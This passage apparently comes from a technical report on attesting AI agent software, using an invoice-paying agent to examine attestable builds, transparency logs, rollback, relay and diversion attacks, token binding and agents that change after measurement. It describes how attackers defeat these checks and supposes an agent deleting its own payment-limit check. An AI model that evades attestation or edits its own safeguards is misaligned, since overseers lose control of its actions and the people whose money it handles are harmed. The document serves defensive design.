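#### Builds inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build itself inside a TEE and attesting to it. They call this an attestable build. For the invoice agent it would work as follows:

1. The build service starts a virtual machine from a public image inside a TEE, and the platform measures the image.
2. A small program in the image, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox. The sandbox downloads the agent's source and reports its hash to the client.
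3. The client stores this hash and refuses any later replacement. Only then does the build begin, because build scripts can run arbitrary code and might try to substitute the hash of some other source.
4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the hash of the finished agent.
5. The client requests an attestation report that covers the build image, the source hash and the hash of the finished agent.

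The report certifies that this source produced this program. A verifier can check it almost instantly without repeating the build, so timestamps and file order no longer matter. The prototype built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. It added about 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% with a stricter sandbox.

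The verifier still has the same problem with the build image, which needs its own reference value. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first build image reproducible. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a build system from their own company, Confidential.ai, that has a reproducible image. A verifier can rebuild this image from public source and add its measurement to those it accepts. This image can then certify any number of programs that are not reproducible.

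The certificate is also only as reliable as the TEE. Hugenroth and colleagues assumed that encrypted memory would resist probes on the memory bus, but TEE.fail later disproved this. Someone with an extracted attestation key could forge a certificate that links the invoice agent's clean source to a malicious program, and every verifier relying on it would accept that program. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a large cloud provider, host the build machine.

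Another protection is to run a reproducible build on hardware from several vendors and require identical results. A false certificate would then be accepted only if an attacker had compromised all of them.

A mathematical proof could remove the dependence on hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) considers proofs that a particular compiler turned a given source into a given program. Imamura regards current proof systems as impractical for heavy tasks such as whole software builds, because the resources they need grow with the complexity of the computation.

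Arko and Asad stress that an attested build proves where a program came from, not that it is safe. If the invoice agent's source contains a backdoor, the TEE will still build the program and certify it.

#### Public logs of releases

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. The log combines the hashes of all its entries in a tree, whose root is a single digest. Anyone can use a short proof to check that the tree contains a particular entry, or that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent witnesses need to compare what they receive.

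Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the log contains the measurements of all code that runs on the service's machines. Before sending a request, a device obtains the attested measurements of several machines and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match a release in the log. The device acts as both verifier and relying party.

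Apple also promises to publish every production software image so that researchers can compare it with the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, checking the log's consistency and downloading the images. But Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from the binaries. Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after logging it, and during that time devices can send data to software that nobody outside Apple has been able to inspect.

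In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that binaries will be published as before and describes a similar append-only log listing all the Google machines in the service. Such a log would help against attacks that use a key extracted from a server bought elsewhere. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during that summer's preview.

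For the invoice agent, a log would mainly prevent secret releases. A developer who wanted to redirect one customer's payments would have to enter the altered version in a log that all customers and researchers could see. The log would not stop the developer from entering it, and if nobody inspected the entry, the payments service would accept that version like any other. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that a log could also link a security audit to a particular version of the source. A verifier could then require an audit entry as well as a release entry.

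#### Audits of private code

The developer may refuse to publish the invoice agent in any form, to protect trade secrets. Imamura proposes auditing the source inside a TEE, so that the payments service learns the result without seeing the code. The audit might be a security scan, a check of a formal proof or a review by an AI model. The TEE then issues a certificate that ties the result to the hash of the source.

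This certificate is useful only in combination with an attestable build. Let h be the hash of the agent's source, b the hash of its build settings, and m the measurement in the running agent's report. In simplified form, the certificates cover

```
build certificate:  (h, b, measurement of the finished agent)
audit certificate:  (h, b, audit settings, verdict)
```

The verifier checks that h and b are the same in both certificates and that the finished agent's measurement equals m. If these checks pass, it can conclude that the running agent comes from the source that produced the verdict. The programs that build and audit the agent must be open to inspection, or the verifier would have to trust whoever supplied their reference values.

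If the invoice agent is a Python script on a server with a TPM, it needs no build certificate, because the file hash that Linux's IMA records is the hash of the source. That hash covers only the script, so the verifier has to check the interpreter and any libraries outside the script separately.

The developer chooses which certificates to present, so it could run twenty different audits and show only the one that the agent passed. Imamura advises relying parties to specify in advance the audit and settings they require. The value of a verdict also depends on what the audit checks. Imamura's prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes. An invoice agent could send every tenth payment to the wrong account without containing any of the mistakes Bandit detects.

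The prototype produces a valid audit certificate for a Python script, but it does not include the attestable build or the verifier's comparison of the two certificates, so the full chain has been designed but not implemented.

### Frequent releases and old versions

Every new release of the invoice agent has a new digest, and so does every rebuild with a patched library. The verifier must add the new value to its list before anyone installs the release, or unaltered agents will fail the check. It also has to keep some older values because customers update at different times. If the developer releases a version every week and customers take up to two months to install it, the verifier has to accept about eight versions at once.

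The list of accepted values grows much faster if one digest covers several parts that change independently. With eight program images, five system prompts and three sets of tool descriptions in use, a combined digest has 120 possible values. Separate digests reduce the list to 16, but the verifier may then accept combinations that nobody has tested together.

Suppose release 12 of the invoice agent has a flaw that skips the payment limit when an invoice is in a foreign currency, and release 13 fixes it. A dishonest administrator reinstalls release 12. The program is what the developer published, the hardware measures it correctly and the digest is on the list, so the agent gets its token. This is called a rollback attack, and it requires no forged evidence. If the verifier never removes old digests from its list, an attacker can install the most vulnerable release the developer has published.

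A digest doesn't indicate whether a release is old or new. The verifier must therefore remove release 12 from its list, or the developer must include a version number in the signed evidence so the verifier can set a minimum. Imamura notes that a verifier can also keep a list of forbidden hashes, such as those of library versions with severe vulnerabilities. This works directly if the machine measures each library as a separate file. If the measurement covers the whole image, the verifier has to know which images contain a vulnerable version. Kettle's build records could show this because they list each program's dependencies.

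An append-only log has to keep the entry for release 12, so Hugenroth and colleagues propose publishing revocation notices in the log and requiring an up-to-date proof from it. The verifier also needs a current copy of its own list. Bicakci (2026) observes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that the strength of attestation evidence depends partly on how fresh the reference values are. A verifier that last updated its list a month ago might still accept release 12, even if the report were only a second old.

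Developers may also have to replace build and audit certificates. If a chipmaker revokes the firmware version a TEE was running when it issued a certificate, the certificate no longer passes, and the developer has to repeat the build or audit on an updated machine. Imamura points out that if the build is not reproducible, the new certificate may be for a different measurement, in which case the developer has to redeploy the agent even though its source has not changed. With a reproducible build, the developer can replace the certificate and leave the agent running.

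It is also difficult to decide when to revoke a release. If the verifier rejects release 12 on the day release 13 appears, customers who have not updated can't pay their invoices. If it waits, attackers can use the flaw in release 12. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that reproducible builds have a drawback here: people need the source code to check an urgent fix, but that code also shows attackers what was wrong with the previous version.

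## Linking the evidence to a request and deciding on access

The payments service now has a reference value it can trace to reviewed source code. It still has to establish the fourth premise, that the program requesting the token is the one the report describes. This premise can be false even when every signature is genuine and no key has leaked from the hardware.

### Relayed reports

Suppose a dishonest hosting firm owns two machines. Machine B runs the approved invoice agent in a confidential virtual machine, while machine A runs a version with the altered tools T*. When A asks for a token, the exchange goes as follows:

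1. The payments service sends A the nonce r.
2. A passes r to B and asks for a report, just as the payments service would.
3. B's processor signs B's measurement M together with r.
4. A returns B's report to the payments service as its own.

```
report = Sign(B's processor key, M || r)
```

The verifier finds a genuine key, the right nonce and the approved measurement, so it gives the altered agent the token. This relay attack needs no forgery, only a second machine that runs the approved software. The nonce proves that B's processor signed the report after the verifier issued r, but it doesn't prove that B made the request. More frequent challenges don't help, because A can forward every one of them to B.

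Encrypting the connection doesn't help either, because the encrypted connection ends at A while the report comes from B. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, study the same problem in the other direction, where a client sends secrets to an attested service. The client may check a valid certificate and a valid report that belong to different machines. An attacker can then read each request and pass it on to the real service. The client still gets correct answers, so the responses don't reveal the attack.

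### A fresh public key in the report

To prevent relaying, the scaffold on B can generate a key pair when it starts and keep the private key sk in protected memory. The report has a field that software inside the TEE can fill, and the scaffold puts a hash of the nonce and its public key pk there:

```
report = Sign(B's processor key, M || H(r || pk))
```

The requester sends pk along with the report and signs the token request with sk. If A relays B's report, it cannot sign the request because it doesn't have sk. If A sends its own public key instead, the hash in the report won't match that key.

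A could still ask B to put A's public key in the field or to sign A's request with sk. The approved scaffold must do neither, and it must never export sk, since the hardware doesn't enforce these rules. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that SEV-SNP firmware signs the contents of this field without interpreting them. A valid report therefore doesn't show how the software generated the key or who else has a copy. They also mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers. Whoever reviews the scaffold for the third premise must therefore also review how it handles keys.

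On a server with a TPM, an unapproved program could request a quote over its own public key, because the TPM signs for any program that has permission to use it. The quote would describe the whole server accurately. The log might list the unapproved program, but it wouldn't show which of the listed programs holds the private key. In PRA-TLS, Sasaki and colleagues use SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, to allow only one measured program to request quotes. Their design also detects evidence from another machine. Two enclaves derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine and are signed by the same developer, and one of them uses this key to check the evidence before accepting it.

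| What the report covers | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Replay an old report |
| Measurement and nonce | Relay a fresh report from another machine |
| Measurement, nonce and public key | Impersonate the agent with a stolen copy of its private key |
| Measurement, nonce and a secret of the current connection | Steal a token that the agent has already received, unless the token requires a key |

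### Analyses of attested TLS

Protocol designers often build the evidence into TLS so that neither side has to sign each request separately. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client chooses a secret number x and sends g^x, and the server chooses a secret number y and sends g^y. Both sides can then compute g^xy and derive the encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot. The server also signs the handshake with a longer-lived key, and its certificate links that key to its name.

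Attested TLS adds an attestation report about one or both ends of the connection. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) classifies the designs by whether attestation happens before, during or after the handshake. In slides from the same month, Sardar (2026) lists replay and diversion attacks on pre-handshake designs, and diversion and relay attacks on intra-handshake designs.

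#### Diversion

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a protocol proposed at the IETF. Both protocols send the evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and one compromised TEE anywhere is enough to attack every such connection. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) lists TEE.fail and WireTap among the attacks that have since exploited this weakness.

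As with extracted keys in general, the remedy is to check whose machine signed the report. *TEE Anchor* does this by proving that the machine belongs to a particular organisation.

#### Relay attacks on the handshake

Sardar, Dubeyko and their co-authors assumed that designers had fixed diversion, and looked for relay attacks that remained. Using ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, they modelled seven ways of linking a report to the handshake and found attacks on all of them. The seven include using the client's nonce, the server's public key and combinations of the two.

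The attack on the public-key version works if the attacker has stolen the server's temporary private key. The attacker uses it to accept the client's connection and opens a second connection to the genuine server. The two connections have different shared secrets:

```
client and attacker:          s1 = g^(x·a)
attacker and genuine server:  s2 = g^(b·y)
```

Here a and b are numbers that the attacker chose. The report covers the server's public key, which is the same in both connections, so the client accepts the report. If the report covered a hash of the connection's shared secret instead, the genuine server would include H(s2), and the client, expecting H(s1), would detect the mismatch. Sardar and colleagues argue that only such a secret prevents relaying, and recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides have finished computing it.

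One affected product is Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI workloads. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that Cocos AI's evidence covered the key but not the channel, and adds that an attacker must first extract the key, through physical access to the server or through attacks that leak data from the processor. Sardar and colleagues give this flaw a severity score of 7.5, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. These scores make the flaw look easier to exploit than it is, because an attacker needs something like Fabricked to get the key.

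The finding has good support. One vulnerable specification was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the vendor Privasys moved two of its implementations to attestation after the handshake. *TEE Anchor* still calls designs robust if they include the server's certificate in the report. That is reasonable if the certificate's key stays secret, but the attack begins with a stolen key.

These models cover only servers that attest to clients. The invoice agent is the client when it contacts the payments service, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about that configuration. But the basic danger is the same, because anyone with a copy of the agent's sk could use it from another machine.

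#### What an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues set out what is sufficient for a successful relay. Let T be the credential that proves the service's name, R access to a protected environment that the client would accept, and B a copy of the secret that lets the service receive data. An attacker succeeds with either of these combinations:

```
T and R
T and B, on an ordinary machine
```

In many designs, the report covers the public key whose matching private key proves the service's name. T then includes B, so an attacker who steals that private key can receive the client's data on an ordinary machine. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, uses separate keys for these. The service keeps its usual certificate, while the report covers g^y, the public value that the server creates for each connection. Someone who steals the certificate's key still doesn't know y. Software on the client's machine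 holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, so neither the applications nor their TLS libraries need changes. In tests on Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential-computing platform, one-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a design that runs one TLS connection inside another.

Linking evidence to a TLS connection is less useful if the connection ends before it reaches the right program. Large services often decrypt traffic at a gateway, so the program behind it never has the connection's secret. If the payments service works this way, having the agent sign its requests with sk is simpler, because the signature passes through the gateway unchanged.

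### The invoice agent gets its token

Before the agent's first payment, the company registers with the payments service and states which machines may act for its account and which approved measurements it accepts. The rest of the process uses the key pair that the scaffold generated at start-up.

1. The scaffold asks for a token and sends pk. The payments service obtains a nonce r from the verifier and passes it on.
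2. The scaffold requests a report that covers M and H(r || pk). It returns the report with the measurement log, and signs the whole request with sk.
3. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, the firmware version, the nonce, the log and each digest. It then signs a result that includes pk.
4. The payments service checks the verifier's signature and the request's signature. It also confirms that the machine belongs to this company's account.
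5. It issues a token for that account, valid for five minutes:

```
token = Sign(service's key, account || limit 500 || expiry 10:05 || H(pk))
```

6. To pay an invoice, `send_payment` submits the token with a payment order signed with sk. The service checks the signature, the limit and the expiry time, and that it hasn't already processed an order with the same number.

The token includes H(pk) so that a program that copies the token can't use it to bypass attestation without also having sk. The payments service can tie the token to the key with DPoP, a standard OAuth method.

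Advance registration keeps out a stranger who runs an unaltered copy of the scaffold. A dishonest administrator who knows the company's password can still start the approved scaffold and have it request a token, but an altered agent on another machine can't use that token.

A verifier can fail to check that evidence was produced for the current request. In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) submitted TPM evidence to a local copy of Veraison, an open-source verifier whose unmodified reference scheme did not compare nonces. A payments service that relied on such a scheme without adding the comparison would accept an old report if its signature and register values were still correct.

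The service that issues tokens or certificates also becomes a valuable target. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, has a central service that gives certificates to attested programs. An attacker who took over this service could issue false certificates and impersonate those programs to any program that accepts the certificates. *C8s* runs the service in a confidential virtual machine, and an operator checks its attestation by hand at deployment. The payments service could keep its token key separate from the verifier's signing key and check each payment against both the token and the verifier's signed result. Stealing one key would then not be enough to misuse an account.

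### Releasing a decryption key

Attestation can also control the release of a decryption key. Suppose the company replaces its hosted model with one on its own server. To keep the weights confidential, the model's provider delivers them encrypted and releases the key only to approved software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published on 23 September 2026, describes a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The attested software is the program that runs the model, not the scaffold, but the same method could protect a file that only the invoice agent should read, such as the list of suppliers' account numbers.

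A manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the approved serving programs. It also states what hardware evidence the provider requires. The model's builder and a custodian, which operates the key-release service, both sign it. The release then works like this:

1. The serving program asks the key-release service for the key and receives a challenge that it can use only once.
2. It generates a temporary key pair and returns a report that covers the challenge and the public key pk. If the manifest requires a GPU, it adds the GPU's evidence.
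3. The service checks the report against the manifest, and checks whether anyone has revoked the approval.
4. It encrypts the model key with pk and sends the result.

```
package = Encrypt(pk, model key)
```

A machine that relayed someone else's report would receive this package but could not open it.

The service must already have a record of which manifest applies to the weights. Otherwise an attacker could submit a request with a new manifest that approves an altered serving program and carries valid signatures from the attacker's own keys.

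Imran Siddique, who wrote the article, ran a small example. The service released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so the example tested only the policy check, not the encrypted delivery or any hardware. The project's 91 conformance tests also passed, but these are the developers' own tests and don't cover the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique works for OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing.

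The payments service can stop honouring a token at any moment, but the model's provider can't take back a key that a program has already used. WCM therefore requires the serving program to renew its authorisation regularly, and to stop and erase the key if renewal fails. The provider has to rely on the reviewed program to do this. Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python code doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory. He also notes that attestation doesn't remove a function for exporting the weights if the approved program contains one.

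A TPM can do something similar without a key-release service by encrypting data so that only a machine with particular register values can decrypt it, which Sasaki and colleagues call sealing. The company would not need a network connection to unlock the file. However, each update to the measured software would change the registers and lock the new version out until someone sealed the data again. The provider also could not refuse a later request.

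### How long a token should last

If an attacker takes over the agent just after it receives a five-minute token, the attacker can use that token for up to five minutes. A shorter lifetime reduces this period but requires more checks. Five-minute tokens require 96 checks in an eight-hour day, and payments stop if the verifier is unavailable for longer than a token lasts.

The token's lifetime alone is a weak limit on losses. An agent that can make one payment of 500 every second could make 300 payments in five minutes, a total of 150,000. If the token also limits total payments to 2,000, the attacker can take at most 2,000 with it, so the company could reasonably use a longer lifetime.

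Renewal detects a changed scaffold only if something has measured the scaffold again since the change.

### When a check fails

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes putting attestation evidence in an agent's identity token, which also identifies its model and the person it acts for. The proposal recommends this evidence but does not require it. Each service decides whether to deny access when the evidence is missing or fails a check, and has to consider why the check failed.

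The tests with Veraison show that a verifier can give more than a yes or no. When the register values matched, it gave the machine's software an affirming score of 2. When they didn't match, the score was 33, a warning, and the overall result was negative. After Sokolov changed one byte inside the signed evidence, Veraison gave every category a score of 99 and reported a problem with the signature. A service could use such differences to choose a response:

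| Result of the check | Possible causes | Response from the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Forgery or damaged data | Refuse and alert the company |
| Wrong or expired nonce | Replay or a slow connection | Send one new challenge, then refuse |
| Unknown digest | Tampering or a release that the verifier hasn't listed yet | Refuse payments until someone has identified the changed file |
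| Digest of a withdrawn release | A missed update or a rollback attack | Refuse and require an update |
| No answer from the verifier | An outage or deliberate interference | Issue no new tokens |

Refusal is the safest response, but harmless updates will sometimes trigger it, as they did in the Keylime experiments. The payments service might therefore give an unrecognised agent reduced permissions, such as being able to prepare payments but not send them.

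Any reduced permissions that a service grants after failed attestation must be safe to give to a program written by an attacker, because an attacker can fail the check on purpose. Even a read-only token would let an altered agent copy the company's payment history. If the service accepted an ordinary password whenever attestation failed, attackers would skip attestation.

Human review has a similar weakness if the reviewer depends on the agent for information. An altered scaffold could show an employee the correct account number and submit a different one. The payments service should display the order it received on a page or device that the agent can't control. Reviewers also need to know which component failed, which is another reason to report separate digests.

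### Proposed formats

An agent's developer can't support a different report format for every service. Most proposals for a common format build on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an IETF standard for a signed set of statements about a device or its software.

The draft *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adds fields for a hash of the model's weights and architecture, an identifier for the training data, and the network addresses that the agent may call. Another field can point to a list of software dependencies. One report can contain separate entries for several agents, or for several models within one agent, each with its own hash. When the model runs on someone else's servers, its entry should give an identifier that the verifier can compare with a statement from the provider.

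The draft mentions prompts and tools only as things attestation might cover in the future. It has a field for an agent's capabilities, but the field contains text descriptions, not hashes of the tools. Changing the invoice agent's system prompt or rewriting `send_payment` would therefore not change any required value. The draft could describe a locally run model well, but the payments service would need other evidence about the scaffold.

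Sokolov's draft concerns what the agent does after it gets access. For each action, the agent's software creates a signed record with separate digests of the authority for the action, the instruction and the outcome. The record also refers to recent hardware evidence about the machine. In Sokolov's example, which is close to the invoice agent, someone approves payments to one supplier, up to a fixed amount and before a set date. The verifier appraises the machine, while the service checks separately that the supplier and amount fall within the approval and that the action number is new. If the agent attaches the wrong approval to a payment, the service should refuse the payment even if the machine passes appraisal.

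The record remains the agent's own account. Sokolov states that linking it to hardware evidence doesn't turn a reported outcome into an observed one. If the agent records a successful payment, the payments service still has to check this against its own books. The tests used a simulated TPM and did not include the complete record format or the decision about authority.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has a similar scope and more commercial support. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) describes a portable record that combines an agent's runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool use. The record draws on EAT and several other standards. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026.

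| Proposal | Status | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EAT profile for AI agents | Individual Internet-Draft; version 01, from February 2026, had an expiry date of 27 August 2026 | Three authors, the first of them at Huawei; optional fields for 5G and 6G networks |
| Action records | Individual Internet-Draft; version 05, from August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 | One author |
| TRACE | Open specification under the Linux Foundation | OPAQUE, chipmakers and other contributors |

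The first two are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, so neither has the IETF's endorsement. TRACE's backers have an interest in its success because AMD and Intel make the processors that produce the hardware evidence, and OPAQUE sells software for those processors. An open format under a neutral foundation limits their control, but they would still benefit from the demand for confidential hardware.

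The arrangements for TRACE were unsettled when it launched. Help Net Security reported that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later corrected its article because the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements. Both outlets cite nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many organisations use it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did". Sokolov's caution also applies here, since a signed record of a tool call doesn't prove what the call did in the outside world.

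### Who decides which scaffolds to admit

A service that can recognise an approved scaffold can also refuse every other one, including harmless ones. The service has some good reasons to be selective. An unfamiliar scaffold may resend requests so often that it overloads the service, or lack a step in which a person approves payments. OpenAI found that its production scaffold greatly reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems, which suggests that some safety controls depend on the scaffold. Support staff also struggle to diagnose faults in software they have never seen.

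Anthropic made a similar case in January 2026, when it began blocking third-party scaffolds, including OpenCode, from using Claude subscribers' logins. An Anthropic engineer said these tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code supplies, which made it hard to help users with usage limits and account bans. In April, the company stopped covering use through third-party tools such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions, so users had to pay for it separately. Third-party scaffolds could still access the models through the paid API.

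Critics saw this as lock-in. A flat-rate subscription can cost a heavy user far less than paying for each request, so the restriction gives that user a strong reason to choose Anthropic's scaffold. Both explanations can be true, since a subscription priced for one pattern of use may lose money on another. The restriction relied on contract terms and software checks, such as the client check in Claude Code. A determined user might imitate that check, but attestation rooted in hardware would be much harder to get around.

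That difference was central to the trusted-computing debate of the early 2000s, when the computer industry first promoted TPMs. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that software companies could use them to make switching to a competitor's products more expensive. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in 2003 that others could use attestation to enforce their policies against a computer's owner. He proposed an "owner override", which would let the owner choose which configuration the machine reported.

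An override would let the owner change software without losing access. It would also make the second premise false, because the payments service could no longer tell an honest report from one that the owner had chosen. If the company wants protection from its own administrators, it can't let them use the override either.

Google met the same objections in 2023 with Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to let websites request signed evidence about a visitor's browser and device. Google hoped to reduce advertising fraud, automated accounts and cheating in games. Mozilla and other browser makers feared that websites would admit only a few approved browsers. Google had considered withholding the evidence from a small, random share of visits to discourage websites from turning away everyone without it. It abandoned the proposal that November and turned to a narrower one for web content embedded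 in Android apps.

Random withholding would not suit the payments service. If the service accepted agents without evidence, an attacker could pose as an agent that was randomly withholding it. If the service refused them, honest customers whose agents withheld evidence could not pay their invoices.

Attestation can also reduce privacy. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that services could use an agent's identity details to track it across services, and that delegation records may reveal how a company is organised. TPM designers developed direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. But the strongest protection against extracted keys is to accept only listed processors, which requires a service to know which processor it is dealing with.

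How much control the payments service needs over the choice of scaffold depends on whom the check protects. If it protects the company's money from a tampered agent, the company can choose any scaffold, have it reviewed and register its measurement as the reference value. The service then only confirms that this scaffold is running, and has no reason to exclude a competitor's product. If the service needs protection from its customers, it can't let them set the reference values. It could still publish its requirements and accept any scaffold that an independent reviewer has found to meet them.

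## Code that changes after it has been measured

Suppose the invoice agent starts at eight in the morning on a machine that takes measurements only at start-up. The payments service renews the agent's token every five minutes. At noon an invoice arrives in Swiss francs. The agent can't convert the amount, so it downloads a currency-conversion tool and starts using it. At the next renewal, the service requests a new report, and the TPM signs the same register values as it did all morning. The verifier finds only approved digests, so the service renews the token, even though the agent now contains a program nobody has reviewed. Every signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, but the fifth premise is false because the agent has changed since the machine measured it.

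### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks something and later acts on the result, although the thing it checked has changed in the meantime. An attested agent has at least four such gaps:

| Gap between | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing a file and loading it | Another program replaces the file | Hashing the same copy in memory that will run |
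| Loading the file and signing the report | The agent acquires a tool, or an attacker alters its memory | Measuring or preventing changes during the run |
| Signing the report and issuing the token | An attacker saves a good report and then changes the agent | A nonce |
| Issuing the token and making a payment | The agent changes while its token is valid | A short token lifetime |

The problem is common in agent software. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and identifies four root causes of the weaknesses they describe, one of which is authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". This affects permissions, files and tool registrations. In a related flaw, since fixed, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered the dialog asking whether to trust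 it.

*Mind the Gap* tested defences on 66 tasks in which an agent checks something before acting on it. The defences rewrote prompts, monitored the state of checked items and merged tools so that the check and the action happened together. With these defences, the share of runs in which an item could change between the check and the action fell from 12% to 8%, which is too small an improvement for a service that handles payments.

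### Six ways an agent can change

The following changes happen after the launch-time measurement, so it doesn't detect them. Some of them show up in the measurements after the next restart, when the machine measures its files again.

| Change | Example | Does a restart reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loads a tool or skill during a session | The agent downloads the currency converter at noon | Yes, if the agent keeps it among the measured files |
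| A remote tool changes behind the same name | The operator of an online converter alters its results | No |
| The model writes code and runs it | The agent runs a ten-line script that adds up bills in three currencies | Only if the agent saves the script among the measured files |
| Someone edits a prompt or the agent's memory | The agent notes that a supplier always bills in dollars | Yes for a measured prompt file; memory has no approved value |
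| The agent rewrites its own scaffold | The agent deletes the payment-limit check from the control loop's file | Yes |
| An attacker corrupts the running program's memory | A malformed invoice overwrites part of the agent's memory | No, because the restart also removes the corruption |

If the agent rewrites its control loop on disk, the files no longer match the running program, because the machine keeps running the old loop from memory. The new version takes effect at the next restart, or sooner if the program loads parts of its code on demand. Memory corruption instead alters the running program and leaves the files correct.

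Like the online text-recognition service, a remote currency converter can change without affecting any measurement of the agent. The company can limit this risk by comparing each result with a second source of exchange rates.

An agent can pass a script that the model writes to the Python interpreter as text, without saving it to a file, so Linux's IMA has no new file to hash. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that IMA works best for compiled programs and files installed in advance, and may miss scripts that an agent loads dynamically or generates while running.

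### Measuring a tool before it loads

The scaffold can extend a register whenever it loads something new. Intel TDX gives each virtual machine four registers that software inside it can extend at run time, alongside a fixed measurement of the machine's initial contents. AMD SEV-SNP's report has no such registers, so a virtual TPM has to provide them.

The scaffold can reserve one register for tools added during a session. At noon, it does the following:

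1. It downloads the converter's code and description into memory that only the scaffold can write to.
2. It hashes that copy and adds an entry to the log.
3. It extends the register.
4. It runs the same copy.

If the scaffold hashed the file on disk and then opened it again to run it, another program could replace the file between the two steps. The scaffold also has to extend the register before the converter runs, for the same reason as in a measured boot.

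The scaffold uses a separate register for added tools, so adding a tool doesn't change the register for the scaffold's own files. Start-up software normally needs some of the four registers, and even four would be too few to give each tool its own, so the verifier still relies on the log to identify individual tools.

The payments service detects the converter when it next requests a report, which could be up to five minutes after the installation. Until then, payments go through as usual. The service then renews the token only if the verifier has a reference value for the converter.

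Hashing a small tool takes very little time. Most of the work is in reviewing tools and maintaining reference values for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. No reviewer could approve every tool an agent might find, so the company would have to restrict the agent to a much shorter list.

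Removing a tool is difficult to record. If the agent deletes a converter, the register still contains the converter's digest, because software can only extend the register. The scaffold could log the removal, but the converter may have altered the scaffold while running, so the verifier could not trust the entry. A restart gives the verifier a more reliable starting point.

This method also depends on all new code passing through the scaffold's loader. If the agent can start programs with a shell command, it can bypass the loader and run unmeasured code, unless the operating system measures those programs.

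### Fixing the tool set for a session

The company can instead prevent the agent from adding tools during a session. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the runtime, the part of the scaffold that loads skills, should check them at start-up, before it reads any outside input, and then freeze the set until the session ends. Someone has to restart the runtime to load a new skill.

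Under this rule, the agent can't install the converter at noon. The scaffold puts the Swiss invoice in a queue and continues with the others. Someone at the company adds an approved converter and starts a new session, and the machine measures the converter along with everything else. The launch-time measurement then remains accurate for the agent's local tools throughout the session.

The delay may be only as long as the restart if the converter already has a reference value, but the invoice could wait for days if nobody has reviewed the converter. The company could avoid the delay by preinstalling every tool the agent might need, but an agent that has been tricked could then misuse tools it rarely needs.

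Metere also covers edits to a skill that the runtime has already loaded. A person must approve the edit, and the runtime logs the decision with digests of the skill before and after the edit. The edited version counts as a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could load an approved converter and rewrite it, and the runtime would still treat it as approved.

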